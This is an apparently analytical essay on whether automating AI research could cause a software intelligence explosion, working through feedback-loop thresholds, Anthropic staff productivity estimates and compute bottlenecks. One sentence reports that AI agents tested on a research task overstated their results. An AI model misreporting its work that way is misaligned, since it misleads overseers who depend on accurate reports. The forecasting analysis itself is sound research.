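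As software approaches its limits, r_cog falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limits. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered one sixth of the distance. At the median values, this happens before the pace doubles. In that case, most of the speed-up comes from the initial eightfold jump, and progress accelerates only slightly afterwards. The more extreme outcomes need an r_cog well above 1, distant limits or both. Evidence that raised the estimate of r_cog from 1.2 to 2 would therefore change the forecast a great deal, even though both values are above 1.

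Forethought's overall results, published more than a year before the METR report, were these:

| Progress from software alone, in years at the recent overall pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| Ten years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

The 60% in this table and the 60% for accelerating progress are almost equal by coincidence. If the initial jump is 16-fold, r_cog is 0.8 and the remaining input is set to Forethought's median, then ignoring the limits, each doubling takes about 5% longer than the last, but software still doubles about 28 times in the first year. That is seven years of software progress at the recent rate of four doublings a year. Forethought would count it as three and a half years of overall AI progress, because compute had supplied the other half. With a twofold jump and an r_cog of 1.2, progress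 accelerates, but the first year brings only a little more than one year's worth.

Forethought also tested some objections to its model. In one variant, some of the efficiency gains go into shortening training runs, because faster progress is of limited use if each new model still takes months to train. This hardly changed the probabilities. In another, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. That variant starts from an earlier date, with a higher r_cog and more distant limits, and it raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to about 32%. Forethought describes the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers. The rough ranking of outcomes is more useful than any single percentage. Forethought considered several years of progress in one year likely and ten years possible, but thought thirty would require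 a major change in how AI works.

### Why automation speeds up progress even if the loop fades

In the first version of his post, Davidson put the speed-up from full automation without acceleration at "2-3x". In the revised version he wrote only "much faster". Two effects produce this speed-up when the product is below 1.

One cause of faster research is the sudden increase in research labour when AI systems replace people. A company with thousands of human researchers could have the equivalent of millions, thinking faster and working around the clock. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine an AI company with the same compute as today's but far fewer researchers and much less time to think. Anyone who expects that company to make much less progress should also expect a company with a vast number of fast automated researchers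 to make much more. However, if the product is below 1 and compute stays fixed, the faster pace gradually declines as ideas get harder to find.

A more lasting effect appears if compute keeps growing. At present, the number of human researchers grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation, more compute lets a company run more AI researchers and train better ones, so research labour grows along with the hardware. The feedback loop then amplifies every gain. Suppose the product is 0.8 and some outside source, such as new hardware, produces a 1% improvement in software. The better software does more research, which yields another 0.8%, which yields another 0.64%, and so on. The series adds up to 5%. In general, the loop multiplies the growth that comes from outside by:

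1 / (1 − product)

The multiplier is 2 if the product is 0.5, and 3 if it is two thirds. Davidson uses the same formula in his speed-up calculator, with r_cog as the product, and assumes that compute for training and running models grows at a constant exponential rate.

A simple example with invented inputs shows how this leads to figures like "2-3x". Suppose growing labour and growing compute contribute equally to software progress, and automation doubles labour's contribution before the feedback loop begins. Software progress becomes 1.5 times as fast (0.5 × 2 + 0.5). With a product of 0.5, the loop doubles this to 3 times the old pace. If software is half of all AI progress and compute continues as before, overall progress becomes twice as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 3). With a product of two thirds, the loop triples the initial gain, so software progress becomes 4.5 times as fast and overall progress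 2.75 times. The speed-up can therefore be large even when the product is well below the threshold.

The METR report suggests that the lower end of the 2-3x range may be too low. Davidson's best guess from the calculator was 2.1 times the old overall pace, while METR's estimates imply that AI alone had already brought Anthropic to about 1.7 times that pace, well before full automation. Either the remaining steps to full automation add surprisingly little, or 2.1 is too low, or Anthropic's recent pace is a temporary burst that can't be compared with a long-run rate. Davidson doesn't explain why he replaced "2-3x" with "much faster", but the vaguer wording fits this evidence better.

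### Loops beyond software

These calculations either fix the amount of hardware or let it grow at a steady rate, but AI could also speed up hardware growth. Davidson and colleagues estimate a probability of about 65% that AI designing better chips would sustain acceleration by itself, and about 80% that AI and robots building chip factories would. They add the r values of the separate loops together, so loops that are each too weak alone can be strong enough in combination. Their estimate is about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% for all three loops. Like their 50% estimate for software alone, these figures don't account for people deciding to slow things down. Someone who concludes that the software loop fades could therefore still expect an intelligence explosion, though a slower one that depends on new chips and factories.

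Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put this idea into a general economic model. Research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output across the economy pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. They also run a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, which assumes that software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors is. The simulation reaches a singularity, the point where growth becomes infinite in the model, within six years.

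That condition is more general than the software threshold but harder to check, because it depends on the returns to research in every sector and on how much of the extra output goes back into research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* leaves it to future work to estimate a condition of this kind from data with the economic loop included.

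## Stage one: how much research labour better AI supplies

Davidson changed his mind most about the first stage of the loop, in which more capable AI supplies more research labour. He now calls this stage "much stronger than I thought". Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index in one year, and Davidson thinks the company's research labour grew fast over the same period. He would have expected that much extra labour to require a much bigger gain in capability.

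Davidson gives no number for the research labour that better AI supplies, and METR's main estimate covers only the pace of progress. Estimating the labour behind that pace means calculating backwards from it or asking the people doing the work.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra works backwards in three steps, beginning with the split between algorithms and training compute. Since training compute grew no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve 3 times as fast (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens this range of 2.5 to 3 to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. The lower half of her range fits METR's estimates better, since they imply that AI alone made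 progress about 1.7 times as fast, which requires algorithms to improve 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast.

The next step goes from algorithms to labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, and she combines them with the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard tool in economics:

research effort = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Forethought's model has the same form and, at its median values, the same exponents. If compute is unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast needs 4 to 9 times the labour.

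Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, more researchers and more compute made up for this and kept progress steady. At a faster pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner while the human workforce still grows at its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, the labour needed may be about 10 times what people would supply without AI, though she says the figure could be much higher or lower.

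With Forethought's median values from the previous section, this last step depends heavily on how long the faster pace has lasted. Suppose software used to double four times a year and now improves 2.5 times as fast. At first, this requires about 6 times the unaided level of research labour. After four months, software has doubled about two more times than it would have at the old pace, and the labour needed is about 12 times the unaided level. After a full year, it has doubled six extra times, and the labour needed is about 50 times the unaided level. Nobody at Anthropic reports a figure close to 50. Either AI has driven the faster pace for well under a year, which would fit METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, or the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than Forethought assumed.

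Cotra's figure of 10 refers to speed. She compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and she doubts that Anthropic could have got the same effect by hiring any number of people. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response by the AI safety group Redwood Research to an earlier Anthropic announcement, calls this "serial labour acceleration". Ten times as many staff would be worth much less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work. Having AI do 90% of the work could also be worth much less, depending on how one counts it.

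### The labour estimate depends on stage two

Cotra squares the speed-up in her second step only because she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. In general, labour must grow by a factor equal to the speed-up in algorithms raised to the power of 1 divided by labour's share. Redwood Research's best guess for that share is 0.55, but it also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the factor by which labour must grow for each share, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find.

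| Labour's share of research effort | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

For algorithmic gains to come 2.5 times as fast, research labour must have grown about 4-fold if its share is 0.7, about 6-fold if it is 0.5 and about 21-fold if it is 0.3. A smaller share means that extra labour makes less difference, so more of it was needed to produce the pace METR found. Someone who thinks scarce compute severely limits research, and who accepts that AI caused most of the speed-up, has to conclude that AI multiplied research labour many times over.

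In the notation of the previous section, the observed pace gives the product a × s (how much research effort rises as models improve), but not how much of it comes from a (capability to labour) and how much from s (labour to effort). Davidson's conclusion that stage one is much stronger and stage two only slightly stronger therefore relies on what he already believed about compute. The condition for acceleration depends only on the product, but the split matters a lot if compute becomes a tighter limit later, since a high a would then have been making up for an s that is about to fall.

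Even a cautious version of the calculation implies more research labour than forecasters had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. With Redwood's weights (two thirds of progress from algorithms, and a labour share of 0.55), that would require 1.4 to 2 times the labour. METR's figure for AI alone, 1.7, requires about 3.7 times the labour on the same weights. The probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive of the forecasts Lifland and colleagues had published less than three months earlier.

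Davidson's comparison also depends on how much capability the models gained. If saturated benchmarks hide some of the newest models' progress, those models gained more than two years' worth of capability. That additional capability would then explain the extra labour, and stage one would be closer to what he used to think. In its post, Redwood Research similarly said that a surprisingly large boost from AI could mean either that models help more at a given level of capability or that they are already closer to the major milestones than people thought. Only the first explanation bears on stage one, and Redwood Research said the second would account for almost all of the change in its own timelines.

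### What staff report

Surveys of Anthropic's staff give a more direct estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026 the company polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that access to the model Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. By October, the average in the informal Slack polls that METR saw was about 12. Cotra notes that this is close to her own estimate of 10. The match supports her estimate only weakly, since a different labour share or a few more months of fast progress could have moved it to 4 or to 50.

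Redwood Research didn't believe the March figure of 4. Its low-confidence guess for the same model was about 1.55, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would say a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. Anthropic also expected the true value to be somewhat below 4. If Redwood Research was right about March, and staff overstated their October speed-up by the same factor of about 2.6, the October figure falls from 12 to between 4 and 5. Under Redwood Research's weights, that still makes the overall pace about 1.9 times the old one, so METR's estimate could be right even if the self-reports are badly inflated.

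People have misjudged their own speed before. The best-known example is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which chance decided whether open-source software developers could use AI on each task. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of the gap to inexperience with AI, which no longer applies at Anthropic. The trial also used models from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its result is weak evidence of how useful AI is now. It is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time they save.

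METR could not run another randomised trial because developers had come to strongly prefer working with AI. In a later survey, engineers and researchers estimated that AI sped them up by around 2 times. By February, METR (2026) was also experimenting with automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts to estimate how much time the agents save.

Kwa's own estimate uses the amount of code merged instead of self-reports. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI sped up nothing else, they are now 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive under the Cobb-Douglas formula. The estimate barely changes with how easily coding and other research work substitute for each other. If they substitute easily, researchers shift time towards coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain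 the eightfold increase. Explaining it takes a very large speed-up per hour if they substitute poorly, because researchers then have less use for extra code.

The bigger problem is that the extra code may be less valuable than its volume suggests. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's estimate falls to about 2 after correcting for wordiness of that size in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code. Staff may also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Those fixes were probably valuable, but less so than four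 more years of work from Anthropic's best researcher would have been.

Kwa estimates about 2.5 for the help from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. Under Redwood Research's weights, 2.5 implies that the overall pace in the spring was about 1.4 times the old one. This is close to dprkay's guess of 1.5 for much of 2026, and it leaves room for a large increase by October.

### Coding, checkable tasks and everything else

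AI may have become very good at some parts of research without getting much better at the rest. METR's headline estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so companies can train models by trial and error. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and nobody can check those decisions automatically.

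If the objection is right, it limits how much labour AI can have added. Suppose coding was half the job and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Then even instant code would make researchers only twice as fast. Kwa's more flexible formula has no such ceiling, but under it researchers would need 100 times as much code to become 10 times as productive through code alone. AI that only wrote code could explain 2 or 3 times as much labour, but is very unlikely to explain 10 times as much.

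In October 2026, Owen and Bye reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that they had tested AI agents on research work other than coding. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also overstated their results. The test covers only one invention, but researchers make algorithms more efficient through inventions of this kind.

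An Anthropic result points the other way. The company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible outcomes, while the agents closed 97%. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Both tests gave the agents a score to aim for, so a lack of checkable answers can't fully explain why they succeeded at this one and failed at the other.

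OpenAI publishes figures on everyday research work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of activity. A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 18 November, estimated how often agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the numbers:

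| Type of task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Since the lower rate was for programming, it is too simple to say that AI is good at coding and bad at everything else.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that index scores greatly exaggerate how useful models are at work. Extrapolation from the scores suggests that the best models in September should have finished 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's records is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch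 AI's staff. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although two of them had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

These findings seriously weaken predictions of full automation that extend a line of index scores, but they weaken Davidson's claim about stage one less. An agent that finishes half of its assignments unaided, and leaves a usable draft of many others, saves a researcher a lot of time even if it isn't good enough to replace an employee. Naam also has almost no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

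METR's own tests from the same month show that models are strong at coding and optimisation but weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of task public models can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It reached up to 27 hours on 20 November. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them. In one of the judgement tasks METR had added, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues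 did find that models are improving on the tasks that are hard to score, though from a lower level.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index intended to measure how much of the company's own research AI does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and fully autonomous in none.

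The index suggests that AI helps with more than writing code, but it doesn't establish that labour rose tenfold. If the 26% of tasks that Claude leads took people no time and AI left the rest unchanged, researchers would be only 1.35 times as fast. To be 10 times as fast, they would also have to do the other 74% more than 7 times as fast. That is possible when AI collaborates on nearly everything, but the share of tasks it helps with doesn't measure how much faster they get done. The grades also come from the model whose usefulness is in question.

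Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, answers the objection about judgement differently. Linch argues that if models with obvious weaknesses have already sped up AI research this much, the work must be closer to a well-defined field like mathematics than to running a business. Anthropic makes the related point that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with truly new ideas arriving years apart. Linch's inference is reasonable for someone who accepts that AI caused most of the speed-up, but it can't persuade someone who doubts this, because the argument assumes it.

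### Whether the rise will continue

If staff reports are taken at face value, the speed-up from AI tripled between March and October. Lifland and colleagues conclude that each extra point on the capability index has recently been adding more to research than the point before, which means that the exponent a has not been constant. This rapid growth may also level off, as it does in one of Anthropic's scenarios. More compute and data might not give AI the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and further progress would then depend on a new idea.

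Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off. This is weak evidence, since an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it bends. A test of judgement provides better evidence. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the person's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April. The results show models improving at a skill that many people expect to remain human for longest, but not that models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when people had gone wrong.

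The steep rise has another possible explanation, which weakens part of Davidson's conclusion. When AI takes over a job piece by piece, the part left to people limits the speed-up. If that part takes half as long as the whole job used to, the work can go at most twice as fast. If it takes a tenth as long, the limit is 10 times, and shrinking it to a twentieth doubles the limit to 20. Labour therefore rises faster and faster as people's part shrinks towards nothing, even if the models improve at a constant rate. Once the job is fully automated, this source of acceleration is gone, and labour grows only as AI gets smarter, faster or cheaper to run.

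Some of the strength Davidson sees in stage one may therefore come from the approach to full automation and disappear once AI research is fully automated. That part is evidence for shorter timelines, though it still raises the chance of an explosion a little. If models can take over research at a lower level of capability than he expected, full automation will begin when software is further from its limits, which in Forethought's model leaves more room for progress to accelerate.

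## Stage two: whether limited compute cancels the extra labour

Researchers can rarely tell in advance whether a new training method will work, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Each test occupies chips for hours, days or weeks. If AI writes the code for ten experiments in the time that one used to take, but the company has chips for only two, the other eight must wait. In his second stage, Davidson asks how much research effort the extra labour adds when compute limits the number of experiments.

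Extra labour can shorten the queue somewhat. Researchers with more time can choose experiments better, run them at a smaller scale and stop failures early. A sceptic would reply, as Davidson explains in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that these savings eventually run out and that each new discovery takes more experiments than the last because ideas get harder to find, so progress on fixed hardware would slow down. Automated researchers also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats the compute for running AI models as a possible bottleneck separate from experiment compute, and a company with a fixed stock of hardware has to divide it between the two.

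### How well labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. Suppose compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. With an elasticity of 2, a company that minimises its costs will use about 20% more compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5, it will use only about 5% more. With an elasticity of zero, the ratio is fixed, because every idea needs its own experiment and is worthless without one.

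The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function turns this into a formula for output. Let E be research effort, L research labour and K experiment compute, all equal to 1 before AI began to help. If labour and compute have equal weights:

E = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

elasticity of substitution = 1 / (1 − ρ)

When the elasticity is below 1, ρ (rho) is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If compute stays at 1, effort cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ), however much labour the company adds. For ρ = −0.5, this ceiling is 4. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas one that Cotra and Forethought use, which has no ceiling.

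| Elasticity | ρ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The bottom three rows are close together at ten times the labour, which Cotra thinks Anthropic may have now, but they differ by a factor of more than eight at a thousand times. Most of the disagreement about compute is about amounts of labour that nobody has yet been able to try.

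The ceilings also depend on the weights. If compute had 70% of the weight instead of 50%, the ceilings would fall from 2, 4 and 32 to about 1.4, 2 and 6.

### Which ceilings the speed-up contradicts

METR's figure of 1.9 covers all progress, so it can't be compared directly with these ceilings. By the estimates in the previous section, algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast if AI doubled the overall pace, or 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast if AI multiplied it by 1.7. Research effort must have risen by about the same factor.

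All of these figures are above 2, the most that extra labour alone could speed up algorithmic progress if the elasticity were 0.5 with equal weights. They therefore contradict that assumption, but only by a small margin. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it made overall progress 1.45 times as fast. That requires algorithms to improve 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast, which is below the limit of 2.

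A ceiling of 4, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.67, is possible but needs a lot of labour. Raising effort 2.5-fold would take about 14 times the labour, compared with about 6 times under Cobb-Douglas. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12, so 14 is not absurd. But 14 times is enough only at the start of the faster period, before researchers have used up more of the easy ideas. With Forethought's estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, keeping algorithms improving at 2.5 times their old pace for four months would take about 250 times the labour. At 2.1 times the old pace, it would take about 22 times. An elasticity of 0.67 is therefore hard to reconcile with the middle of METR's range but not with the lower part.

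At an elasticity of 0.83, four months at 2.5 times the old pace takes about 19 times the labour, compared with about 12 under Cobb-Douglas. Estimates of Anthropic's research labour are far too rough to distinguish 19 from 12, so a ceiling of 32 is compatible with what METR found.

### Whether experiment compute also grew faster

All of this assumes that labour grew faster than before while experiment compute did not. In the LessWrong version of his post, Davidson stated this as a fact about compute in general: "Compute growth hasn't accelerated, only labour." The newsletter version mentions only training compute, as does METR's finding as Lorica reports it. Training compute is different from experiment compute. A company can keep its final training runs on their old trend while greatly expanding the number of experiments.

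Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when AI helps researchers produce more ideas, compute for testing those ideas becomes more valuable, so Anthropic had good reason to increase it in proportion. Tadepalli uses Redwood Research's weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour produced 55% of the gain that METR credits to AI. AI's share of the speed-up then falls from METR's estimate of about 80% to about 44%.

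If he is right, Anthropic's speed-up hardly tests the bottleneck view, because even at an elasticity of zero, 2.5 times the labour and 2.5 times the compute produce 2.5 times the effort. At an elasticity of 0.5, a much smaller increase in compute is enough. Experiment compute 50% above its old trend raises the ceiling on effort from 2 times to 3 times, and 7.5 times the labour then produces 2.5 times the effort.

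Tadepalli's argument rests on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, but that incentive was limited because chips used for experiments can't train the next model or serve paying customers, and buying more takes time and money. Still, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, and it expected this to continue in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. These findings show that Anthropic could have expanded its experiments quickly, but not that its experiment compute grew faster than it had before October 2025.

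Anthropic proposed in September that the public should be able to track how AI companies allocate their compute. Figures that went back far enough would settle the question. Without them, the premise of Davidson's second stage is plausible for training compute but unconfirmed for experiment compute. Davidson's revised post lists experiment compute among the inputs that may have sped up, but only in discussing stage three. He doesn't apply the point to stage two, where it matters more.

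Anthropic's compute also kept growing during the speed-up, even if no faster than before. In a software intelligence explosion, labour would have to make up for the missing compute growth as well as speed up progress.

### The extreme view and the moderate view

Davidson defines the extreme bottleneck view as the claim that extra research labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates with it. In his first version, he wrote that METR's finding "rules out" strong views of this kind that he had "seen economists endorse", but he named no economists. The newsletter version doesn't mention economists and says only that the finding "counts against the most extreme bottleneck view". His summary of stage two also changed from "stronger than I thought" to "slightly stronger than I thought", although both versions describe the update as minor. The later wording is easier to defend because nobody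 outside Anthropic knows what happened to experiment compute, so the finding can't rule out a view about it.

The closest published counterpart to the extreme view is a modelling assumption in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which studies how slower compute growth would affect the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. In their model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, and they point out that this excludes a software intelligence explosion from the start. They adopt the assumption to make a forecast, not to argue that labour could never speed up progress by itself.

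Epoch AI made a less extreme argument in a post that Forethought quotes. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI noted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research, but argued that an elasticity of 0.7 would be low enough to end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. With equal weights, that elasticity implies a ceiling of about 5, or nearly 6 if ρ is rounded to −0.4, as Davidson does. METR's findings are some evidence against a ceiling that low but don't rule it out.

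Davidson wrote in 2025 that he had heard that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries ran from −1.2 to −0.15. The corresponding ceilings on the speed-up run from about 1.8 to about 100. Anthropic's speed-up contradicts only the lowest of these ceilings, and only if experiment compute stayed on trend.

The moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, is that compute "only caps the speed-up at several times today's pace". Suppose Anthropic's software now improves 2.5 times as fast as it did before AI helped. A cap at four times today's pace would then be 10 times the pace before AI helped, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.77. In 2025 Davidson thought the elasticity was most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the cap at 32 times that earlier pace or higher. "Several" is too vague to show that he has changed his mind, but a cap as low as 10 would be a bigger obstacle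 than he expected then.

### Estimates from AI companies

Manufacturing is a distant comparison, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over this period, computation became much cheaper relative to labour. The more the companies responded by increasing compute per employee, the higher the elasticity.

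Their baseline model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour easily replaces compute and limited compute puts no ceiling on progress. Their alternative model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of its largest training runs that a company has enough compute to run. It does this because realistic tests of new ideas may have to get larger as the best models do. This gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

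Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, software progress can become explosive on fixed hardware as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, explosive progress requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the alternative model, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, which they warn could make the result badly wrong. The fixed share also means that, after adjusting for training compute, prices can explain only differences in staff numbers. The near-zero estimate is therefore very weak evidence about whether companies can replace experiments with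 labour.

The baseline result is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate them differently, the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, although they describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results. An elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but with equal weights that ceiling would still be above 300.

Compute can also hold back an explosion without imposing a ceiling. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the Cobb-Douglas formula but gives compute about two thirds of the weight. Doubling labour then raises effort by only about 26%, and the returns to research fall by about two thirds, to below the threshold for acceleration. The post proposes measuring how much compute matters by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. This experiment would be far more informative than another attempt to infer it from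 past spending.

More recent work has not resolved the disagreement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour, but explicitly leaves out the possibility that a shortage of experiment or training compute prevents an explosion.

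### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research than in factories. Economists usually estimate elasticities from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one.

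Elasticities also tend to be higher over long periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested this is because producers eventually invent methods suited to the new mix of inputs. In manufacturing this can take decades, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson adds that the number of experiments can grow even when the hardware is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the CES formula, K then grows along with software, and so does the ceiling. This doesn't help if only experiments near the frontier count, because better algorithms raise the ability of the frontier models too. But Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world had enough compute to run fell over the previous ten years, since the largest training runs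 grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress still didn't slow down, which is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence against 0.67 or 0.83, because research staffs were growing at the same time and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

Davidson also asks how much faster software would improve if a company with today's compute had an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. He thinks a maximum below 10 times today's pace is implausible, and he doubts it is below 30. This is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. His main reason seems to be that AI can improve by several routes, such as extrapolating from small experiments or building better software around existing models, and a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it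 blocked all of them. Overall, he concluded that compute would probably not stop a software intelligence explosion early but might well do so later. He gave a 10% to 40% chance that efficiency gains on fixed hardware would be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

Even if the ceiling on effort is high, progress can stop accelerating well before effort gets near it. In the condition for acceleration, s measures how much extra labour raises effort. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, s stays at 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.83, it starts at 0.5 but falls to 0.39 once labour has grown tenfold and 0.20 once it has grown a thousandfold. With Forethought's median values for the other exponents, this fall takes the product from 1.2 to below 1 when labour has grown about fivefold, and to about 0.5 at a thousandfold.

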